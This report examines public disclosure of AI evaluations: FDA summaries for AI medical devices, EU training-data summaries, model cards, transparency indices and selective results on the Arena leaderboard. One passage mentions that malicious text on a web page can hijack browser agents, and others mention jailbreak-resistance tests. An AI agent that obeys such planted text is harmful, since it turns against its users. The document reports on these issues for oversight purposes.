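*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. Most are for radiology, and nearly all took the 510(k) route, which requires substantial equivalence to an earlier device, called the predicate. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the FDA authorised 168 AI devices in 2024, 159 of them through 510(k). The other nine took the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device that have no predicate.

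FDA guidance sets out how reviewers decide whether a new device is equivalent to its predicate. They check that the predicate is legally on sale and has the same intended use. If the technology is also the same, the devices are equivalent. If it differs, the reviewers ask whether the differences raise different questions about safety or effectiveness. If they do, the device can't use this route. Otherwise, the reviewers judge whether the maker's test methods are acceptable and whether the results show equivalence.

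A maker can often do all this without testing the device on patients or their records. The FDA tells makers that most 510(k) devices don't need clinical data. The predicate doesn't have to use AI. Almarie and colleagues found that the 2024 devices relied on 141 different main predicates, 50 of which were not on the FDA's AI list.

### What the summary must contain

The maker writes the summary and submits it with the rest of the filing. The regulation, as published in the eCFR, requires the maker to name the predicate, describe the new device and its intended use, and compare the two devices' technology. If the case for equivalence also relies on test results, the summary must include a "brief discussion" of the tests and their conclusions. For clinical tests, it must describe the subjects "where applicable" and discuss the safety or effectiveness data, including any adverse effects. The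 regulation does not mention sample size, measures of accuracy, or the subjects' race or sex.

The FDA's guidance, which isn't binding, recommends much more, including the study design, the number of patients at each stage and whether the study met its main goal. Its sample summary for an imaginary surgical stapler even reports that chest pain was more common with the stapler (32% of patients) than with the predicate (17%).

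The FDA says it intends to verify that each summary is accurate and complete, and it may ask the maker to revise it. It says it wants the summary to reflect the information that supported its decision. A summary could do so and still omit something a hospital would want to know, such as how well the device works for older patients.

A maker may file a short statement instead of a summary, and can switch between the two until the FDA reaches its decision. The FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k) Statement* gives the wording, which commits the maker to give a copy of the filing to anyone who asks within 30 days of the request. The maker can't charge for the copy, which must include any adverse safety and effectiveness information, but not patient identifiers, trade secrets or confidential commercial information.

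A statement contains no test results, but it entitles a reader to far more information on request than a summary provides. The FDA still encourages makers to choose the summary for transparency, which is probably sensible because few doctors will write to a company and wait a month for a technical file.

### How an accuracy figure can mislead

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Accuracy is the share of all the test's results that are right. A test can have high accuracy and still have very poor sensitivity.

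Suppose a company tests software that looks for bleeding in the brain on 1,000 scans.

| | Scans with a bleed | Scans without a bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags the scan | 20 | 10 |
| Software clears the scan | 30 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 |

The software classifies 960 of the 1,000 scans correctly, so the company can truthfully call it 96% accurate. Its specificity is 99%, but its sensitivity is only 40%, because it misses 30 of the 50 bleeds. Software that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate on these scans. If half the scans had shown a bleed, the same software would have been about 69% accurate.

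A good sensitivity figure can also mislead if the company doesn't say how many patients it tested. Suppose a better version finds 90% of bleeds. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true figure runs from about 60% to 98% if the version found 9 out of 10 bleeds, but from 88% to 92% if it found 900 out of 1,000. Even the total number of scans may not show how reliable the figure is, because a sample of 300 contains only 15 bleeds if 5% of the patients have one.

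Sensitivity also depends on the mix of patients. If the software finds 95% of large bleeds and 45% of small ones, its sensitivity is 90% in a test where nine in ten bleeds are large, but 70% in a hospital where half are small.

The maker can also choose the cut-off above which the software flags a scan. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) covers the package inserts of 20 products on sale in Japan. One product checks chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia. Its maker tested it on 297 images, 106 of them abnormal. At a low cut-off, its sensitivity was 98.1% and its specificity 36.6%. At a higher cut-off, sensitivity fell to 53.8% and specificity rose to 91.6%.

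These figures imply an accuracy of about 59% at the low cut-off and 78% at the high one. Publishing only accuracy would make a device look better at the high cut-off, which misses almost half of the abnormal images, while publishing only sensitivity would make it look better at the low cut-off, which raises many false alarms. This insert gave both measures at both cut-offs, so readers could judge for themselves.

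### What researchers found in the summaries

Many US summaries don't give enough information for that kind of judgment. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the summaries for 691 devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and July 2023. Only 46.7% gave a sample size, 53.3% gave the type of study, and 4.5% gave the participants' demographic characteristics. Reported sample sizes ranged from 5 to 374,160, with a median of 300. Sensitivity appeared in 24.0% of the summaries and specificity in 22.0%.

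Reporting was somewhat better among the 168 devices from 2024. Almarie and colleagues found that 49 summaries, or 29.2%, gave both sensitivity and specificity. In their discussion, they say that less than one fifth gave "complete" figures, which conflicts with this count unless they meant something stricter. Patients' sex appeared in 43.5% of summaries and race or ethnicity in 15.5%. Almarie and colleagues compare the 15.5% with an earlier review of devices authorised up to 2023, in which only 3.6% reported race or ethnicity.

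Sensitivity and specificity don't apply to every device on the FDA's list, which includes whole scanners and software that improves images but doesn't detect disease. The share of summaries that lack these figures therefore overstates the gap in reporting, though the studies don't show by how much.

A summary may also lack clinical results because the maker never ran a clinical study. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) found that 55.9% of 903 devices had a reported clinical performance study, 24.1% had documents stating that there was none, and 19.9% had documents that didn't say either way. For this last group, a hospital can't tell whether a product was never tested or had poor results. Even where the maker reported a study, the documents gave its design only about half the time and the device's sensitivity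 36.2% of the time.

In 2021 the FDA recommended more transparency about AI devices and more monitoring for bias. Lin and colleagues compared devices cleared before that year with later ones.

| What the researchers found | Before 2021 | 2021 to July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate results for groups such as women or older patients | 2.5% | 19.3% |
| Test data available online | 1.6% | 28.4% |
| Whether the test used old or newly collected data | 39.4% | 52.4% |
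| Results of a safety assessment | 36.8% | 13.4% |
| A related peer-reviewed publication | 43.7% | 31.9% |

The comparison can't show that the FDA's recommendations caused the improvements, since the devices may also have changed. Publications may have become rarer only because researchers had less time to write about newer devices. The fall in reported safety assessments is more troubling, and time since clearance can't explain it, because makers write the summary before the FDA decides whether to clear the device.

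Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used a language model to read 1,227 summaries from 1995 to 2025. The share that mentioned testing at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%, while the share that described a prospective study, which collects data after the study begins, stayed at around 10%. The model's answers matched earlier human readings of 130 summaries 86% of the time for multiple sites and 97% of the time for prospective studies, so the broad trends are probably right. However, the rise in reported multi-site testing may mean that makers tested at more sites, or only that they became more likely to mention doing so. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results partly reflect how transparent the documents are. Some summaries described the tests in a few sentences, and others took several pages.

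Abulibdeh and colleagues searched outside the summaries for clinical trials and linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Twelve of these had posted results, and three had tested outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital.

The researchers found the trials through links on the FDA's summary pages and would have missed any that weren't linked, so makers may have tested more devices this way than the three implied by the paper's title. Windecker and colleagues had found prospective or randomised studies for 53 devices in a smaller sample. The count of publications also depends heavily on the method. The census found papers for 0.9% of devices because it counted only those tied to a registered trial, while Lin and colleagues searched by product and company name and found papers for 39.4%.

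### What the FDA may have seen

A figure missing from the summary may still be in the maker's filing with the FDA. The agency asks makers for reasonable detail on all test procedures and results, and they must certify that they have omitted no material fact. If the filing isn't enough, the agency can demand more information. Under the rule in eCFR, it treats the filing as withdrawn if the maker doesn't respond with that information within 30 days.

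All these studies therefore measure what makers report to the public, not how well they test their devices. Abulibdeh and colleagues similarly point out that a lack of published evidence doesn't necessarily mean deficient oversight. New York's hiring audits apparently have no comparable oversight.

But the FDA's access to the filing doesn't guarantee that the tests were thorough. The makers of nearly a quarter of the devices that Windecker and colleagues examined reported doing no clinical performance study. The FDA's access also doesn't help a hospital choose between two products, because the FDA decides whether each is equivalent to its predicate and doesn't compare which finds more tumours.

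Makers may also leave out sample sizes and patients' race for the innocent reason that the regulation doesn't name them. A company that copies the format of its last successful summary will repeat the same omissions without considering how the results look.

### Whether the omissions hide weak results

Windecker and colleagues found that a large proportion of the devices with published figures scored above 0.80 on sensitivity, specificity or a related measure. This could be because makers published only good results, or because the FDA cleared only devices that work well.

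Two studies of recalls come closer to an answer. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 devices, 60 of which had been recalled. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty.

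*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the 903 devices from the study by Windecker and colleagues and put makers that did not say whether they had done a clinical study in a separate group.

| What the maker reported | Devices | Share with a recall |
|---|---|---|
| A clinical performance study | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical performance study | 218 | 7.8% |
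| Neither | 180 | 7.2% |

Devices whose makers did not say whether they had a study were recalled at close to the same rate as devices whose makers admitted having none. The simplest explanation is that most of the makers who did not say had no study either, although some could have been hiding bad results.

Product type may explain much of the difference in recall rates. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. Hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to the AI. Lin and colleagues list recalls for low battery life and for scanners loud enough to damage hearing. If makers of such equipment are also less likely to report a clinical study, devices without a reported study will be recalled more often even if no company is hiding anything.

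Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware, which Lee and colleagues do not list among the factors they adjusted for. They estimated that devices with missing information had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a reported study. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference or with a large one. Ren and colleagues still count this as an association because they required only an 80% probability that the true ratio was above 1. Their model also adjusted for problems that users and makers reported after the device went on sale. That could hide part of a real effect, since a badly tested device may cause the problems that lead to its recall.

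Neither study compares the results that makers left out with those they published, so neither can show that the omitted results were worse. A researcher might be able to test this by requesting the filings for a sample of devices and checking whether the sensitivities missing from the summaries are lower than the published ones. The eCFR's *Confidentiality of information* makes safety and effectiveness data on devices in the FDA's two lower-risk classes available for public disclosure once the agency has classified the devices. Nearly all AI devices belong to those classes. Trade secrets could still be exempt, and some filings will contain no sensitivity figure because the maker never measured it.

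## Training-data summaries in the European Union: a mandate with an official template

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires a summary of training data, not of evaluations. It is still a useful comparison because it applies to many of the companies that publish safety reports on frontier models, and because the EU gives them an official form to fill in. OpenAI, Google and a collaborative Polish project must all answer the same questions, whereas a US device maker can decide whether its public summary mentions a sample size.

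### What the template asks for

Providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", following a template from the AI Office. The duty also covers free and open-source models. According to the act's preamble, the summary should be "generally comprehensive" but not "technically detailed", and should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights.

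The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has three sections. The first identifies the developer and the model and gives the kinds of data, their rough size and the languages. The second lists the sources of the data. The third describes how the developer respected copyright holders' opt-outs from data mining and removed illegal content. The form also has a field for links to earlier versions of the summary, whereas New York's employers don't have to keep earlier versions of theirs.

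The second section demands more detail about some sources than others.

| Source of the data | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Free public datasets | The name of each large one with a link, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it used any, and of what kind (text, images and so on) |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
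| Websites it crawled (copied automatically) | The crawlers' names and behaviour, the dates, the types of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Its own users | Whether it used their data, and from which products |
| Other AI models | The names of models on the market that generated training data, and information about any others |

A public dataset is large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. A developer that used 5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public text must name every public text dataset above 150 billion tokens. Small companies may list only the top 5% of domain names or 1,000, whichever is fewer.

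The Commission chose these levels of detail partly to protect trade secrets. Developers don't have to disclose how much of their data came from each source or exactly how they curated it. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) objects that such laws don't reveal the practices and reasoning behind a dataset.

The size bands are also so wide that a developer can answer this question correctly and tell readers very little. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, and the top band has no upper limit. Maynard, who keeps a dataset of these summaries, found GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and a small open model with three billion parameters all in the top band.

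The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. A developer must publish the summary by the time it puts a new model on the EU market, but has until 2 August 2027 for models already on sale by then. The AI Office could not enforce the rule during the first year, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Since 2 August 2026, a violation can lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

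### How researchers graded the first summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) divides the template into 242 metrics. For example, the field for the developer's name and contact details became two metrics. A sufficient answer scores 1, a partial answer 0.5, and a missing or unusable answer 0. Important questions carry more weight.

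Each metric belongs to one of six dimensions. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score. Accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score, which is meant to show whether people could find, understand and act on the information. One researcher scored each summary and another checked the scores.

By January 2026 the researchers had found four documents labelled as public summaries, plus a similar one from Microsoft.

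| Model and developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3, SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3, Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The exact percentages may be unreliable. The paper describes each total as the average of the section scores, but SmolLM3's usefulness scores average about 70%, not the reported 86%, and Bielik's average about 83%, not 71%. On those averages, Bielik would rank above SmolLM3.

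Microsoft's document scores poorly by any method. On whether public data was used to train Phi-4, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". But Phi-4 came out before August 2025, so Microsoft did not yet have to publish a summary for it, and Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether the company had meant the document as one.

A high grade can also mean that a developer had little to disclose. Bria AI trained its model only on licensed data, and the template requires almost no information about such data. The researchers skipped questions that did not apply, so Bria lost no marks for its short answers.

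### A year without enforcement

The same search in January found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, some large developers had instead published a few sentences about training data in their model documentation. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements.

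In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that the companies were taking advantage of the year without enforcement. The dates on OpenAI's documents fit that suspicion. OpenAI dated the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) 29 July and the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) 30 July, days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

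An earlier survey by Maynard found no completed templates from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI, and attributed this to the law's dates rather than defiance. The later deadline for old models explains many of the missing summaries, but not the one for Anthropic's Fable 5, then its newest flagship. Anthropic had caught up by the end of July. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records that the company released Claude Opus 5 on 23 July and last updated the model's summary a day later.

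Blankvoort and colleagues also argue that if small teams can complete the form, wealthy companies can too. This is convincing on cost. But the developers of SmolLM3 and Apertus apparently relied on public datasets and did no crawling of their own, so they could answer by naming datasets that anyone can download. A company that has crawled a large part of the web has more to list, more competitors who would like to see the list, and more website owners who might sue.

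### What the large developers left vague

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, repeated the search when enforcement began. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), posted on 7 August, reports 39 summaries, and the researchers had graded 38 of them. They thought another 20 models should have had a summary. The grades averaged about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

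The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, with 46 models thought to lack one. Both numbers have roughly doubled, so the growth in summaries doesn't show that developers have become more likely to comply. Some grades from the list show how far the large developers trail the best small ones.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
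| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | A and B+ | A+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C or C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |

The template largely determines which questions developers address and in what order, but it has much less influence on how fully they answer. According to AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5*, OpenAI's summary matches the template's structure and scored 94% for consistency, 63% for completeness and 45% for comprehension.

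The most important gap is the list of crawled websites, which the template explicitly requires. The researchers found no developer that had named the specific sites it crawled. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and Anthropic's summary gave no information about scraped domains. Some developers, including Mistral, also left out the names of their crawlers, which a website owner needs in order to block them. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but didn't say which of its dated versions, so publishers can't check whether their pages were in the data used.

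Other answers were vague. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content. A reader can't tell from Microsoft's answer whether it filtered the data for that model.

The summaries were also hard to find. The researchers found the Google, Anthropic and Mistral pages more or less by accident, and OpenAI's summaries through a general help page about the AI Act. The Commission wants developers to post each summary in a clearly visible place on their websites and alongside the model wherever they distribute it.

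Finally, it is often unclear which models a summary covers. Google used a single document for a broad family of models, although the researchers thought it had trained them in significantly different ways. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for related models, which often showed important differences. The Commission allows a shared summary only if the content would be identical for every model, and the developer must name them all. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) extends its disclosures to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", which leaves readers to work out which releases those are.

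This uncertainty also affects the count of missing summaries. The researchers listed GPT-5.6 Sol as lacking a summary, but said OpenAI might not need a separate one if Sol was built on GPT-5.6 Luna, which has one. Google has 14 of the 46 models on the later list, and may believe that its family summaries cover some of them.

### Reasons for the gaps

A developer could fairly complain that the question about crawled websites is unclear. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the template doesn't specify whether to measure scraped content by file size, tokens or something else. A site full of photographs might rank high by file size but low by tokens. This ambiguity could excuse an imperfect list, but it wouldn't excuse leaving the list out. The Commission's explanatory notice provides a better excuse, because it describes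 the list as a summary "in a summarised narrative form". A developer might take that as permission to describe the kinds of websites it crawled, although the form plainly calls for domain names.

Developers may also regard the list as a trade secret, since it could show competitors where to find good data. The Commission considered this when it wrote the template. It let developers keep licensing deals and the exact mix of data private, but still asked for the domain names.

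The list could also help people sue. The Hungarian company Like Company has sued Google over its chatbot's use of news articles. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advised the EU's Court of Justice to treat the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that the company's articles had trained Gemini. A list of crawled domains might provide that support, at least for a website large enough to appear in the top 10%. For smaller sites, the Commission only recommends that developers answer when a rightsholder asks.

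Large developers therefore have both a commercial and a legal motive to omit the list. Outsiders can't tell from the summaries which motive matters more, and they can't compare the summaries with the training data. The only evidence is the omission, but it is unusually clear because anyone can see which question the developer left unanswered.

The letter grades are more open to dispute than the omissions. They depend on how the researchers interpreted the act and the notice, and the AI Office may read them differently. Blankvoort and colleagues also counted optional fields as mandatory to reward developers that gave extra detail, so a developer that meets only the legal minimum loses marks.

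The graders were not neutral about how much developers should disclose, either. Mozilla funded the work, according to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). Gahntz leads Mozilla's AI policy work and, according to Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency*, helped write an earlier proposal for the template. That proposal asked for precise figures on dataset size and make-up. The AI Office replaced these with broad ranges, a change Open Future criticizes in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*. OpenAI, for its part, calls for "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based" regulation in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*.

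California has a similar law that requires only a "high-level summary" of training data. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave general descriptions there too. Developers seem to have disclosed more on the EU's more demanding form, but not the specific details a copyright holder would need.

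### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in dealings with the office, calls the office's earlier approach very cooperative. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

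The EU sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about their separate safety duties. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the copyright requests went to developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

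A request is not a finding that a company broke the law, and the Commission does not appear to have fined anyone over a summary so far. The requests may still have prompted some companies to publish. In early August the researchers could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance are now on their list. Those three might have been preparing their summaries before the requests went out.

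Virkkunen's account suggests that the Commission began with developers that had published nothing or had not replied to it. This is sensible, but it gives developers that have published nothing a reason to post a vague summary quickly. Whether developers later add the missing domain names will depend on whether the AI Office also pursues incomplete summaries. The Office can check that a developer has filled in the template correctly and demand corrections, but it will not check whether a particular book or article was in the training data.

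## Model cards and leaderboards: what developers report when they may choose

The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish some information about their training data, though it can be vague. Until recently, few laws required these developers to publish test results. Most of the results they published were voluntary and usually appeared in a model card or on a public leaderboard.

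### Where model cards came from

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), by a group made up mostly of Google researchers, proposed that developers release each trained model with a one- to two-page record called a model card. The group worried that serious errors came to light only after a model was in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made far more errors on some groups, including darker-skinned women.

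An average can hide errors like these. Suppose a face detector finds 950 of 1,000 faces, or 95%. If 900 of the faces are lighter-skinned and it finds 882 of them (98%), it finds only 68 of the 100 darker-skinned faces. Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted separate results for each relevant group and condition, and for combinations of groups. They illustrated the need for combinations with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The women in the company's offices were White and the Black workers in its factories were men, but the judges reasoned that a company with many women and many Black workers could not have discriminated against Black women.

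A card would also describe the model's intended uses, the test data, and why the developer chose particular measures and groups. Developers could adapt the sections and didn't have to reveal proprietary methods. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that cards would become standard partly because they help potential users choose between models. This reasoning resembles the unraveling argument and has the same weakness, since it works only if users hold a missing result against the developer.

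### What developers put in the cards

Hugging Face runs a website where anyone can post a model. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined all 74,970 models on the site in October 2022 and found model cards for 32,111 of them (about 43%). Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then searched the cards for keywords to see which sections developers had filled in.

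| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections gave results such as accuracy, so roughly 4% of all cards did. Those results tended to be averages over the whole test set, although Mitchell and colleagues had wanted developers to break such averages down.

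Neglect probably explains most of these gaps. Of the 639 cards with a section on environmental impact, 542 seem to have got it from model-building software that fills it in automatically. Writing a detailed card by hand took one of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, about 40 minutes. After the researcher did this for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, their weekly downloads rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models. A developer who skips 40 minutes of work that might attract users is more likely to be careless than secretive.

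*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports on a smaller sample of 100 Hugging Face model cards, of which over 90% included evaluation metrics but only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its outputs. This sample is too small and too different from the earlier one to measure a trend.

A voluntary card can still be very useful. In November 2026 OpenAI released an image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material, with a card that detailed its evaluation. Online platforms had relied on a few classifiers whose makers published little evidence of how well they worked. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, including Mitchell, write in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (2026) that the card gives people in the field the information they need to use such a system well.

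### Transparency scores and missing safety tests

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the computing power they used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

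Changes in method account for some of this rise and fall. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the researchers revised the indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. They also had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Mistral. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, perhaps partly because it did not submit a report.

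But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, although it still had the third-highest score that year. Meta's score halved. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-to-last in 2025.

Companies reported many evaluations in 2025, but usually without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, even though overlap can inflate scores.

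Developers disclose less about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel or filling in forms. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no published results from outside testers.

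The researchers found no public information for 198 of the index's 1,350 entries, or about 15%. The share was much higher for safety entries, at 43% for chat agents, 63% for business agents and 64% for agents that browse the web.

Leon Staufer, who led the update, says an agent's behaviour depends on its planning, tools and memory as well as its underlying model. A company that builds an agent on GPT or Claude might reasonably point to the model's system card, but tests of the model in ordinary conversation might miss some of the agent's risks. For example, security researchers found that malicious text on a web page could hijack a browser agent. Staufer considers it a weak form of "safety washing" when developers publish full information on abilities but little on safety. The developers may also have had little to publish because they had run few safety tests.

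Model developers show a similar preference. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that almost all leading developers report scores on tests of ability, such as programming, but seldom on tests of safety or fairness. According to AI News, Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model in the report's table with results on more than two of these tests. Only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, which measures resistance to prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Most models had no results for fairness, security or human agency.

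A developer with an empty cell in that table may still have run its own safety tests and reported them in a system card. Readers then can't compare the model with its rivals.

Results also depend on the test conditions. Stanford HAI reports that several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings under ordinary use on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, but that every model tested did worse under deliberate attack. A developer that published only its rating for ordinary use would be reporting accurately but omitting the weaker result.

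### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Ability scores are plentiful, so a developer can choose among them. The most thoroughly documented dispute over such choices concerns Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena. A visitor to the site types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores. On the usual Elo scale, with ties set aside, the chance that model A beats model B is:

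1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of votes, a lead of 50 points to 57%, and a lead of 11 points to just under 52%.

Developers could also enter unreleased models under anonymous labels. They received each model's score privately, and the site published scores only for publicly available models. A developer could therefore test many variants, release the one with the best score, and leave readers unaware of the others.

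Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tracked these private variants from January to March 2025. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on a separate one for models that handle images. Google had ten and the startup Reka had one. The researchers found none from academic labs.

They did not have the variants' scores, so they estimated the benefit in other ways. In a simulation, the best score rose with the number of variants, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, and another gives about 50 points for 20.

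The researchers also ran an experiment on the real site. Several of them work for Cohere, an AI developer that competes on the leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the site's operators. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

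LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. LMArena objects that the size of the simulated gain depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. It adds that the identical copies' scores were within the normal margin of error, that any developer could test variants, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. However, it also promised that a future version of the policy would explicitly allow every developer to test several variants, which suggests that the old version was not entirely clear.

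The operators are right about the identical copies. The published margins imply a typical error of about ten points per score, so two identical models would end up about 12 points apart on average, and a gap of 17 is not unusual. But a developer with many attempts can gain from luck alone. With the same error, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high on average, by the same arithmetic as for repeated test runs. If the site then collected an equal number of new votes and combined them with the old ones, the excess would fall to about ten points, and it would keep shrinking as more votes were added.

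New votes don't remove an advantage that comes from real differences between variants. LMArena sees no harm in this, because the public gets the model that voters liked best. That defence is fair if the developer releases the same model it tested, and if the preferences of Arena's voters are a good guide to general quality.

Testing private variants also gives a developer users' prompts, which it can use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not apply to votes by people.

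### The Llama 4 score

In April 2025, Meta released a different version of Llama 4 Maverick from the one that took second place on the leaderboard. The announcement attributed the score of 1,417 to an "experimental chat version", words that Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, admits to having missed at first.

LMArena said Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to voters. The site published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, and The Decoder reports that the model's answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The released version came 32nd when the site tested it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

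This is stronger evidence than the count of 27 variants, because outsiders could compare the score Meta published with one it had not published. Meta's statement was accurate, but it gave a much better impression of the released model than that model's own score would have. Outsiders still don't know whether Meta privately tested the released version and left out a poor score, or never tested it on the site.

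### How the leaderboard changed its rules

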